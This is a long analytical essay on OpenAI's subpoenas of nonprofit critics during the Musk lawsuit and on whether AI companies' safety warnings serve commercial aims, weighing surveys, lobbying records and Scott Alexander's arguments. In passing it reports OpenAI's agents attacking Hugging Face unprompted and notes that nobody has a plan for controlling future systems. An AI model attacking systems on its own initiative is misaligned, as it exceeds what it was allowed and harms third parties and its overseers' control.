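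Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later published the Encode requests so that people could judge them, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15* reproduced all nine. Five were about Encode's dealings with Musk or people close to him: whether he had helped found the group, given it money, or coordinated with it on its work, its messages or an open letter. Two of these five also covered Meta, Mark Zuckerberg and the Future of Life Institute. A sixth covered anything about the February bid. These six requests fit the purpose OpenAI gave. The other three went much further. In them, OpenAI asked for the name of every Encode donor, with amounts and dates, every document Encode had about OpenAI's governance or structure, and "all Documents and Communications concerning SB 53", whether or not they involved Musk.

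A group that had campaigned on the restructuring for months would almost certainly reveal its contacts among journalists and lawmakers if it handed over every document about it, although OpenAI didn't ask any group for a list of them. Johnston said the demand amounted to asking him to name every journalist, congressional office, partner organisation, former employee and member of the public he had spoken to about the restructuring. LASST had to search for documents on two California bills, AB 501 and SB 1047. The second was an AI safety bill that the governor had vetoed the year before.

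### Why OpenAI wanted to know

Kwon's explanation started with the lawsuit, in which Encode had filed an amicus brief (an argument from someone who isn't a party to the case) supporting some of Musk's points. Kwon thought it strange for a safety organisation to side with Musk, and complained that Encode's funding had not been "fully disclosed". He wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a commercial interest in hurting OpenAI. Goldman (2025) quotes him in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* as saying that this "raises legitimate questions about what is going on". Kwon called the subpoenas routine and said that the word "all" is standard language that lawyers on both sides then negotiate down.

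That reason applied only to Encode, so Kwon gave another for the rest. He wrote that after Musk sued, several organisations had run campaigns backing Musk's opposition to the restructuring, "some of them suddenly newly formed like the Midas Project". He said this raised questions about who was funding them and whether anyone was coordinating them.

OpenAI's attorney Ann O'Leary broadened the argument. The Decoder reported her saying that the groups "duck, dodge, bob, and weave" about who pays them. She also asked whether their donors have stakes in competitors, which is a fair question for anyone who lobbies for a law. It differs from Kwon's question because a donor can own part of a competitor without any connection to Musk.

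OpenAI had some reason for suspicion. Musk was openly trying to stop the restructuring, and OpenAI's lawyers said in a filing that they had discovered he had been in touch with Zuckerberg about his takeover bid, including "about potential financing arrangements or investments" (*OpenAI lawyers question Meta's role in Elon Musk's $97B takeover bid*). Meta answered that it "did not join Musk's bid" (Fortune, 2025). Talks between two competitors about a deal that would have hurt OpenAI make it a little more believable that they would work together in other ways. But the bid was public, and nothing in those contacts concerned a charity. An OpenAI representative nevertheless suggested, on a call with nonprofits that opposed the restructuring, that the groups were "funded by our competitors", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gets Conspiracy-Brained, Subpoenas Nonprofits*.

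### Were the subpoenas routine?

Michael Page, a former litigator who had worked at OpenAI, criticizes the subpoenas, saying that nonprofits file amicus briefs all the time and that companies very rarely subpoena them for it. Encode's brief addressed one legal question, whether blocking the restructuring would serve the public interest, and it included information about funding. Kwon complained that this disclosure was incomplete, so both men may be right about it. Page's better point is that LASST, The Midas Project and Ekō had filed no brief. He accepts that OpenAI had a right to evidence about Musk's alleged harassment, even from outsiders, provided that its requests were narrow and well founded. Page isn't neutral, since he worked with several of these groups on "Not For Private Gain", but anyone can check his claims against the published requests.

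Timothy Lee, a journalist who has covered such cases for 20 years, said he had never heard of a company behaving like this. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that it was "really hard" to see how these groups' funding was relevant to the lawsuit. He suggested that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay their legal fees.

The request about SB 53 is the hardest to defend. OpenAI made it while the legislature was still debating the bill, which protects whistleblowers at AI companies. Encode had probably heard from current and former OpenAI employees, and complying would have revealed their names to OpenAI. Kwon replied that the company "did not oppose SB53" and had only commented on how it fitted with other standards. But OpenAI had written to Governor Gavin Newsom asking California to treat companies as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with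 a federal agency or joined a framework such as the EU's code of practice. OpenAI had done both, so the change would have exempted it from much of the law. Whether that counts as opposing the bill depends on how "opposing" is defined, but OpenAI clearly had an interest in the negotiations unrelated to Musk.

Calvin believes that OpenAI used the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. Like OpenAI's claim, this is about a hidden motive and needs evidence. The breadth and timing of the requests support it. Calvin also says that OpenAI never replied after Encode refused, whereas a company that badly wanted an answer would normally have gone back to the judge. But Lee thought it plausible that OpenAI had simply hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. Kwon's defence makes that less likely, because he called the requests reasonable when he could have blamed the lawyers. No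 internal message made public so far shows what OpenAI's executives wanted.

### What the subpoenas cost

The dispute burdened the groups, whatever its purpose. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston then tried to buy insurance against legal costs, but every insurer he approached turned him down, and at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. "It kind of made us uninsurable," he told Field. The lack of insurance may do more lasting harm than the subpoena itself to a one-man organisation that publishes accusations against rich companies.

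It is harder to establish whether the subpoenas made people less willing to speak. *The OpenAI Files* drew on confidential conversations with former employees, and anyone thinking of talking to Johnston now had to consider that OpenAI's lawyers might read the notes. There is no way to count how many people decided against it. The groups themselves were not silenced. Calvin waited until Newsom had signed SB 53 to speak publicly about the request concerning it, but only because he didn't want to distract from the bill. His account then drew far more attention to Encode than its brief had. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation worried that the subpoenas would draw press coverage away from the restructuring.

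Some of the sharpest critics had worked at OpenAI. Helen Toner, a former board member, praised some of its safety research but objected to "the dishonesty & intimidation tactics in their policy work". Steven Adler, a former safety researcher, suspected that almost nobody at the company knew about the subpoenas.

Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on "mission alignment", was still an employee when he wrote that "this doesn't seem great", and he said that speaking up might put his whole career at risk. He agreed with Kwon that Musk was "certainly out to get us". But he objected that OpenAI had plenty of public material to use against Musk, and would lose people's trust if it even seemed to go after "the little guy". He compared the episode to the departure agreements of 2024. OpenAI had dropped those after the press exposed them, but this time it stood by its actions.

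### Is there evidence of payments?

There is no evidence that Musk funded Encode. Sneha Revanur founded the group in 2020, when she was 15, three years before xAI existed, so it can't have begun as a front for that company. Musk could have started paying later, but Calvin denies any payment or contact. Kwon's main evidence was that Encode took Musk's side, but a sincere group could have done the same. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist at MIT, pointed out that most of the AI safety community was skeptical of the restructuring. Delaware's attorney general, whom nobody suspects of working for Musk, also filed an amicus brief in the case.

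Encode told OpenAI that it would hand over no documents because Musk doesn't fund it. That doesn't explain why OpenAI shouldn't see Encode's other donors, but two court rulings provide a better reason. In 2010 a federal appeals court ruled in *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* that the First Amendment can protect a campaign's internal messages from an opponent in a lawsuit, and in 2021 the Supreme Court stopped California from routinely collecting the names of charities' major donors. Even a group with nothing to hide would therefore have had good legal grounds for refusing, so its refusal is weak evidence of who funds it.

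The Midas Project's small income makes it an unlikely front for a rival. Johnston said that anyone could look up its tax return and see that it took in less than $75,000 in 2024. "If Musk were funding us, he'd have to be very thrifty about it," he told Field. But *The OpenAI Files* came out in June 2025, so the figures for that year would be a better test.

The San Francisco Foundation had told OpenAI's representatives months before the subpoena that it had no relationship with Musk, financial or otherwise. It has its own good reason to care about the restructuring, because converting a nonprofit can move charitable money into private hands. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that Bell and others saw a parallel with earlier fights over nonprofit health-care companies in California. OpenAI has produced nothing to connect the foundation, Ekō or LASST with Musk except their opposition to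 the restructuring. Encode, The Midas Project, LASST and Ekō had all criticised Musk in public, according to Page. Criticism from four groups is some evidence that he was not their common funder, though people sometimes criticise a funder to look independent.

#### The Future of Life Institute

Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in January 2015 for research on keeping AI beneficial, and both sides announced the gift. He has also served as one of the institute's outside advisers. In March 2023, the same month he incorporated xAI, he signed the institute's letter asking every AI laboratory to pause. A pause would have given him time to catch up, so people had reason to be suspicious of his motives for signing.

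None of this shows that Musk paid for the institute's criticism of OpenAI. The gift came eleven months before OpenAI existed and a decade before the restructuring. Musk gave OpenAI nearly four times as much, so if an old donation from him showed that he controlled an organisation, the case would be stronger for OpenAI than for the institute. The institute has also had a much larger donor since 2021, when Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it tokens that it valued at about $665 million.

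In July 2025, weeks before OpenAI subpoenaed the institute's president, Max Tegmark, the institute published an index in which outside experts graded AI companies on safety. OpenAI got a C, while Musk's xAI and Mark Zuckerberg's Meta each got a D. These grades suggest that Musk and Zuckerberg weren't paying the institute to attack OpenAI.

The institute does have the kind of conflict of interest O'Leary described when asking about shares in competitors. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the institute, is an investor in Anthropic, which got the best grade in that index, a C+. But this conflict is public knowledge, a C+ is a mediocre grade, and the pause requested in the 2023 letter would have applied to Anthropic too.

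#### CANI and the house on Tesla Street

CANI is the one group whose backers were unknown. Newsmax's *OpenAI Accuses Nonprofit of Violating Lobbying Laws, Ties to Musk* (2025) reported that OpenAI tried to subpoena the group, then complained to the California Fair Political Practices Commission, the state's campaign-finance watchdog, that it had broken lobbying rules and had hidden ties to Musk. The group's chair is Jeffrey Gardner, who teaches test preparation for the law school admission test. OpenAI called him a "prop" who served to "hide the true identity" of an opponent.

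Part of OpenAI's evidence was that Gardner lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The owners, an elderly couple, told the *San Francisco Standard* that they had named the company after the street, which "used to be called Tesla Street". They said Musk knew nothing about it. In Gizmodo's slightly different account, Gardner said the name came from a street where he used to live.

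Even before anyone asked the owners, the Tesla name on the deeds of a house was poor evidence that Musk was behind CANI. Someone trying to hide a connection to Musk would be unlikely to use the name of his car company. The name was about equally unlikely whether or not he was involved, so it should not have changed anyone's mind.

But the failure of this argument doesn't show who does fund CANI. Of the seven groups, CANI seems to deserve O'Leary's complaint about evasion most, because it sponsors legislation without telling voters where its money comes from. Ballotpedia (2025) reported that in December 2025 CANI also filed a California ballot measure with Poornima Ramarao, whose son Suchir Balaji had worked at OpenAI and died in November 2024. The measure would have created a state board to oversee charitable research organisations.

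#### The suspicion moves to Anthropic

A California man named Oldham filed his own AI ballot measures on the same day as Ramarao. OpenAI asked the state watchdog to look into his connections to the technology industry and questioned whether he was linked to CANI. Anthropic, the competitor under suspicion this time, said it had nothing to do with the measures, which it opposed, and objected to what looked like "a personal attack on one of our employees". Oldham, who had worked for his family's boat charter business, called himself a "nobody" and said he had never heard of CANI. He had dropped his measures by early March 2026, which SFist (2026) attributed to pressure from OpenAI.

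Anthropic opposed the measures, which is evidence that it wasn't behind them, though a company that had secretly sponsored a measure would also deny doing so. The bigger problem for OpenAI is that it had now suggested that Musk, Meta or Anthropic, who also compete with one another, might be behind its critics. The more suspects OpenAI names, the more likely it is to find some connection by chance, and the weaker each connection is as evidence.

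### What did the courts decide?

The court dispute over discovery about Musk's bid to buy OpenAI revealed very little about the nonprofits. In August 2025, Musk's lawyers objected to OpenAI's "expansive discovery" about the bid. OpenAI's lawyers said their requests were targeted and covered "weeks, not years" (Malay Mail, 2025). A judge who had earlier allowed some of this discovery said the court was reconsidering after seeing how much OpenAI was "attempting to drive through this opening". *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that on 29 August a magistrate judge ruled that further discovery about the bid, and about any role Meta had played in it, would have to wait.

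Calvin and Mowshowitz both cite the judge's criticism in support of the nonprofits. The criticism shows that a court thought OpenAI was asking for too much, but the order that followed was about Musk and Meta, and no judge appears to have ruled on whether Encode or any of the others had to answer. By October the question no longer mattered in practice. "Discovery is now closed, and that's that," Kwon wrote, adding that most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered. By his account, Calvin's lawyer had denied having some of the material and refused to respond about the rest. The subpoenas had produced denials and refusals, and OpenAI has not made public any evidence from them of a payment.

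More documents might not have settled the matter. Musk's side said it had so few papers about the $97.4 billion bid because the people involved had mostly talked. If that is true, Musk's circle could also have reached an understanding with an activist without leaving an email. A payment would still leave a bank record, so OpenAI would have done better to ask only about money from Musk, xAI and Meta. Johnston says he would have been happy to answer that. Calvin says only that if OpenAI had stopped at asking Encode about its funders and Musk, someone could perhaps have argued that it was acting in good faith.

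In April 2026, three weeks before the trial, Kwon asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate Musk for "improper and anti-competitive behavior", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). The letter also accused Musk and Zuckerberg of colluding while Musk looked for damaging information about Altman, according to Gizmodo, which cited the *Sacramento Bee*. This allegation is about competitors attacking an executive, and it doesn't show that either man paid any of the seven groups.

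The trial lasted three weeks and ended on 18 May. After two hours of deliberation, the nine advisory jurors found that Musk had sued too late, and Gonzalez Rogers accepted their verdict and dismissed his claims. The jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit structure (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). They had even less reason to consider who paid Encode in 2025, and no payment from Musk to his fellow critics appears to have come out in court. So OpenAI's victory doesn't support its suspicion that Musk funded its critics, or show that the critics were wrong about the restructuring.

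The litigation may not be over. A week after the verdict, Musk's lawyers were preparing an appeal and a possible second phase on his antitrust claims, according to *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026). OpenAI's counterclaims were also due to follow the trial. If a court ever hears them in full, OpenAI could present any evidence of a secret campaign by Musk then.

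### Which links are missing?

OpenAI has shown a rival's payment to only one critic, the Future of Life Institute, and that payment was old, public and for another purpose. CANI doesn't name its donors and Encode wouldn't name all of its donors, but OpenAI has shown no other concealment, and whether any of those donors is a competitor remains unknown. Nobody has tested whether a funder directed what the groups said, because OpenAI got no documents.

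The critics had some reach and possibly some effect. In May 2025, after months of objections and talks with the two attorneys general, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. When it completed the restructuring in October, the nonprofit retained formal authority over the company and a 26% stake. Bell still thinks the nonprofit and the company are too close, "not just at the hips but at the ankles", because their boards largely overlap. But the attorneys general had the legal power to block the restructuring and could read its terms for themselves, so the change is not evidence that anyone paid the critics to oppose it.

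The claim that Musk secretly funded these seven groups is unproven. It is unlikely for most of them and unresolved for CANI. A neutral accountant could settle the question for all seven by privately reading their bank records and reporting only whether money had come from Musk, Meta or another AI company. That would protect the other donors and every confidential source. Neither OpenAI nor the groups are known to have proposed it.

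## Are the AI companies' own warnings a commercial strategy?

On 30 November 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked, within hours of each other, for limits on their own industry. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted Congress to consider mandatory audits and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. He also wanted the government to be able to block training or releases. OpenAI's Sam Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far a superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) pointed out that most businesses have always fought limits on competition, and concluded that "maybe we should believe them". David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture.

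People who distrust these warnings suspect the companies of seeking rules that competitors can't meet, advertising how capable their products are, or drawing attention away from present harms. These theories need different evidence. For example, the warnings can restrict competitors through regulation only if they lead to laws, but they can advertise a product even if no law passes.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

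In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle, who had worked at the US Federal Trade Commission, published an article called "Bootleggers and Baptists". He had noticed that laws against selling alcohol on Sundays had two kinds of supporter. Baptists, who thought the sales were wrong, gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, profited because the laws closed their legal competitors for a day. The two groups didn't need to cooperate or even speak to each other for both to get what they wanted.

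Marc Andreessen used the "Baptists and bootleggers" model in 2023 to cast AI executives who want regulation as bootleggers. But the Baptists may be right about alcohol even if bootleggers profit from a ban, and an executive may sincerely fear a technology while also expecting to profit from regulating it. Karpf sees Amodei in roughly this way in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He thinks Amodei can't grasp that his moral concerns and his self-interest conflict, and he notes that Amodei isn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares. The sale is a fair test of Amodei's priorities because public shareholders would add to the commercial pressure he complains about.

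*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* counts regulation as captured only if it puts private welfare above public welfare. An accuser therefore has to show that a rule would both help Anthropic and serve the public badly. Nobody can judge the second from Amodei's state of mind, and the companies' lobbying is better evidence.

### Sacks's charge and Amodei's reply

Sacks first made the accusation on 14 October 2025, in reply to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Pietsch reported that Sacks accused the company of fear-mongering and called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) later described a version of the accusation in which the rules would eliminate startups and open-source developers because only Anthropic could easily follow them.

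Amodei replied a week later with *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). His best evidence was SB 53, the California safety law, which exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million from its main duties. Amodei said Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He also said that tens of thousands of startups buy Anthropic's products, so harming them would make no sense.

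The exemption is a good answer, but the point about customers is weaker. A startup that builds an app on Anthropic's models is a customer, while one that trains its own model is a competitor, so a company could want many startups as customers without wanting any as competitors.

Sacks's word "principally" is also hard to defend. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both of California's main AI safety bills, with help from advocacy groups. Anthropic declined to support the first as he had written it, and endorsed the second only days before the legislature passed it.

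### What did the companies ask for?

Four large developers took these positions on the two California bills and on federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws:

| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | Federal preemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for weaker terms, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Endorsed it | Opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025; circulated a bill in 2026 that would override some of them |
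| OpenAI | Opposed it | Asked for companies that follow certain federal or EU rules to count as compliant | Asked for it in March 2025; proposed a federal framework based on state laws in June 2026 |
| Google | Opposed it | Took no prominent position; a trade group it helps to fund opposed it | Asked for it in March 2025 |
| Meta | Opposed it | Reportedly lobbied against it, then called it a positive step | Reportedly lobbied for the ten-year ban |

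Three of the four companies opposed SB 1047, a bill that companies wanting to burden small competitors had good reason to support. It would have required developers to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down, and it would have let the state sue them. Anthropic asked legislators to drop a proposed new regulator and to penalise companies only after harm had occurred or was imminent, which would have made the bill less burdensome for everyone.

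The bill didn't cover small companies' ordinary work either. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) to train. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, he complained that it ignored smaller models that might be just as dangerous. Sacks makes the opposite objection to safety rules, that they cover companies that are too small.

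Meta had a more specific objection, as a publisher of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A company can switch off a model on its own servers but can't recall one from other people's computers. Duties to control a model after release are therefore harder for open-weight developers of any size to meet, and an exemption for startups doesn't help Meta. Such duties could favour Anthropic and OpenAI, which mostly keep their best models on their own servers. But Wiener's bill included a shutdown requirement before Anthropic took a position on the bill, and legislators eventually softened the requirement to exclude copies outside the developer's control.

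Anthropic's case for SB 53 shows a different kind of self-interest. In its endorsement, Anthropic said the law would formalise practices that it and many other leading developers already followed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds the same pattern across the states, where the strictest bills failed and modest ones that mirror existing industry practice became law. A law that companies shape in this way costs them little. It may protect the public too little, but it doesn't impose ruinous costs on small competitors.

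#### Who is above the threshold?

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed federal rules that would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic's earlier *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* also left out startups.

Sacks attacks the first condition. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his complaint that the threshold is about 100 times below the computing used for the leading models. He is right that the threshold would soon cover smaller firms if it were the only condition. An Nvidia H100, a chip introduced in 2022, does very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. At that speed, 10²⁵ operations take about 7 million chip-hours, which cost $14 million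 at $2 an hour, an amount a well-funded startup can afford.

The second condition protects startups, because a company that raises $50 million and trains one large model would have far less than $500 million in revenue. It also protects Sacks's other example, the "long tail of small custom models" that businesses use. California's law counts the computing used to train an existing model as well as any that a developer adds, so a small firm that adapts a large open-weight model might exceed a computing threshold, but its revenue would still be far below $500 million.

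In October *Politico* published a draft bill Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Sacks wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) describes the draft's scope only by its computing threshold. Sacks was right to object if the draft dropped the financial condition Anthropic had proposed in June, but if that condition remained, his warning applies only to startups that have grown large.

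#### The leaked bill

AI safety advocates attacked the same draft as too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compared it with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Both would require outside evaluators to assess the companies, but under Anthropic's draft the evaluators could certify themselves and would need no licence. Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits.

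The draft would also have made a dangerous model hard to stop. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the government could have blocked a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court, which would not have had to defer to the department or the evaluators. State laws on frontier AI would have lapsed, and state courts could not have suspended a model over catastrophic risk.

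In June, by contrast, Anthropic had argued that Congress should override state laws only with rules that were at least as strict, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. After the criticism in October, the company's head of federal affairs said the preemption language was "not precise enough" and would change.

This draft is the best evidence that Anthropic's business interests shape its policy, but it fits Sacks's theory badly. A company that wanted to burden startups with paperwork would not propose cheap audits by unlicensed evaluators. Hashim thinks Anthropic was protecting itself from an administration that had already targeted it. If the public would have ended up less safe, that is still capture, but of the ordinary kind, in which a company asks for lenient rules.

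OpenAI's proposals fit Sacks's theory better. In July Altman called for an international forum, led by the United States, that would certify companies and use access to markets and advanced models to make them comply. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) observed that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams to get through such a process, while startups and open-source developers would find it much harder. In 2023 Altman told the Senate he wanted a licensing agency for powerful models, and a month later *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied to soften the EU's AI Act. OpenAI's federal blueprint of June 2026 would write recent and pending state laws into national law. OpenAI calls this approach "reverse federalism", according to Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security + Technology.

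Amodei's November proposals would probably hurt a leading company more than the draft bill would have. A compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days most hurts the company whose newest model is best at building the next one, and slower companies could use the time to catch up. But if every developer had to wait at each step, the leader might keep its place. The effect on competition depends on details that Congress hasn't written.

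### Does danger advertise power?

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay for criticism that accepts a company's boasts and turns them into fears. For example, if a social media company claims that it can steer people's behaviour, a critic may warn that the company controls their minds, without the critic having checked whether its advertisements work. Vinsel was mainly complaining about academics and journalists. Others have since applied the idea to AI executives, who now make the frightening claims themselves.

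Uljan Sharka, who runs the European AI company Domyn, made the accusation in its crudest form in September 2026. He told VandeHei (2026), in *Europe's $2B AI upstart says OpenAI, Anthropic are lying about safety*, that the technology had plateaued and that the companies trained their "autonomous" agents to behave alarmingly. He said they talk of doom to hold up their valuations before they sell shares, and to gain time to build AI that matches the hype. He didn't mention regulatory capture. Sharka may still be right, but he gains if customers distrust the American laboratories, because Domyn sells companies AI systems that they own and control themselves.

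The technology itself counts against Sharka's argument. He called AI models "digital books" that do what you tell them to, but OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July without anyone asking them to. To fake that, OpenAI would have had to stage a break-in at another company. In November Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind encryption standards meant to last for decades. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but VandeHei and Allen report that cryptographers outside Anthropic, who have no need to protect its valuation, were alarmed enough to form an emergency review group.

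The warnings may still have advertising value. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, found that the companies had used Jacob Coxon's resignation to present themselves as cautious market leaders just when they needed fresh capital. A warning can be true and also attract investors. We can infer little about a company's motive from the warning alone, because a dishonest company with an unremarkable product might publish the same warning as an honest company with a dangerous one.

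The companies' other statements are more useful for answering this question. A company that wants to advertise its AI's power will say that the AI can break codes, but it has less reason to admit that it failed to monitor the AI, or that nobody has a plan for controlling the AI's successors. Investors may well be impressed by a powerful product, but they are unlikely to be impressed by a company that says it can't control it. Employees of Anthropic have nevertheless admitted that nobody has a plan for controlling future systems.

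### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, thinks the September warnings changed the subject. She told the Associated Press that people were again discussing existential risk while neglecting present dangers, and pointed out that armies already use AI to kill people. Developers might prefer to focus on existential risk, according to an essay in the online magazine Flux, because calling attention to a hypothetical threat takes far less sacrifice than dealing with the harm and costs that AI already causes.

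If this claim is right, people can only worry about AI so much, and a frightening story about extinction should leave them less worried about bias or lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They registered their plans beforehand so that they couldn't choose a convenient analysis afterwards. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits. They then said how much various risks worried them.

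The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about present harms. In every condition, participants cared much more about the immediate risks. Hoes called the catastrophic risks "sci-fi doom" when she announced the results, according to *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post that objects to the phrase but accepts the finding. She clearly wasn't trying to help the people who warn about extinction, which makes the result a little more convincing. In the University of Zurich's announcement, she concluded only that discussing long-term risks doesn't automatically make people less alert to present ones.

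The experiment has limits. Reading a few headlines is different from following the news for three years, and survey answers may not predict votes. More importantly, the study measured concern, while Shoker was talking about the agenda. A Senate committee has a limited number of hearings and a newspaper has one front page, so extinction could crowd out other subjects there even if readers can worry about both. To test that, researchers would have to count the subjects legislators and editors dropped.

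Any such effect appears to have been small, since data centers became a major issue in the autumn 2026 midterm elections during the same weeks in which executives were warning about superintelligence. Shoker's complaint that the warnings drew attention away from uncontrolled hacking is also hard to reconcile with Amodei's September essay, which discussed the attack on Hugging Face at length. Her point about military uses is stronger, because his September plan did not address them.

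Extinction is not a very good subject for holding the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about existential risk have not produced lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about their own deaths. In their message tests, concern rose more when the subject was jobs, relationships or mental health. A cynic could answer that companies would want a warning that alarms people without moving them to act, but that answer gives up the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from worrying about their jobs.

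### Alexander's reply

In his October 2026 essay, Scott Alexander calls all three theories "clearly false". He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be incredibly stupid. All three arguments have some force, but he overstates the first two.

#### Are outsiders as worried?

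Alexander relies mainly on the 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues, in which over half of the AI researchers put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 10% or more. Such surveys can suffer from response bias, because people who already worry about AI may be keener to answer. Only about 15% of the researchers invited to the 2023 edition took part, though the organisers paid participants, which should have attracted some who had no strong feelings about the subject. The share who gave at least a 10% chance that year ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on how the question was worded.

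Response bias could make the percentages misleading, but over half of the 1,580 respondents is still about 800 worried researchers, even if nobody who ignored the invitation was worried. Most respondents were unaffiliated academics, so almost certainly hundreds of these worried experts don't work for an AI company.

However, he gives only one figure for a sample that mixes insiders and outsiders, which can't show that outsiders are "just as concerned" as insiders. People with no affiliation can also have financial ties, as Abdalla and Abdalla's study of professors showed. AI risk critics who count such ties against professors who defend the industry can't ignore them here.

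An older survey supports Alexander's argument better than the one he uses. In 2016 Grace and colleagues asked 352 machine learning researchers about the long-run effects of AI, and their median estimate was a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Anthropic did not exist then, and OpenAI was a small nonprofit with no product to advertise, so the companies' recent marketing can't explain the researchers' answers.

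Alexander also cites people who left AI companies, such as Paul Christiano, who quit OpenAI in 2021 to found a nonprofit and has put the chance of doom soon after human-level AI at 50%. People who resign are the most worried, so they don't show what the average employee thinks, but they do show that some people stay worried after they stop drawing a salary. Running an AI company also isn't enough to make someone warn of doom, since Yann LeCun, whose company Alexander values at $3 billion, doesn't.

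#### What did the leaders say before they had companies?

A 62-page transcript records a discussion on 27 October 2013 between Amodei, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others about the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studied the risks of superintelligence. Amodei was then a biologist and, by his own account, joined the field of AI only in 2014. He would not have an AI company to promote for another seven years.

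The discussion shows that he took the subject seriously, but Alexander goes too far in saying that the leaders gave "the exact same warnings", because the debate was about how one nonprofit should work, not about slowing down an industry. Amodei dates his work on AI's risks to 2016, when he and several co-authors published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". That paper is about accidents, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase, and it argues that people can discuss them productively without extreme scenarios.

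In 2017 Amodei, then an employee of OpenAI, said on a podcast that he hoped the growing number of AI organisations could be made to cooperate on safety. He hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who outlined a coalition of laboratories to avoid a "catastrophic" arms race. This is recognisably the plan Amodei published nine years later, when it would have required his own company to slow down.

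The same story weakens Alexander's argument about the other leaders. Hedley told *The New Yorker* that Brockman didn't see how the coalition would help OpenAI beat its competitors, and that he kept asking "How do we win?" In November 2026 Brockman signed the memo calling for shared limits. He may have changed his mind as the technology improved, but his early statements aren't evidence that he is sincere, as Amodei's are.

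In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI began, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May he emailed Elon Musk that if AI was coming anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He feared AI before OpenAI existed, but he also used that fear to recruit the company's first big donor. He was both afraid and ambitious from the start, as in Yandle's model.

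#### Would the plot be bad business?

If the AI companies' warnings are as damaging as some critics say, they are a poor way to make money. Companies don't usually tell customers that their product may kill them, and there is some evidence that the warnings have lost the AI companies goodwill. In August, Fortune reported that another of Amodei's critics blamed him for turning the public against AI, which the critic said had increased opposition to data centers and was making business harder. In October, Curi (2026) wrote in *Washington's message to AI execs* that the current AI leaders were becoming "a monumental political liability".

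This is weaker evidence than Alexander suggests, because companies sometimes adopt stupid plans. The warnings also haven't prevented commercial success so far. Amodei said in a 2025 statement that Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months. The company was already known for its fears about AI during that period, but the figures don't show whether this helped or hurt its growth.

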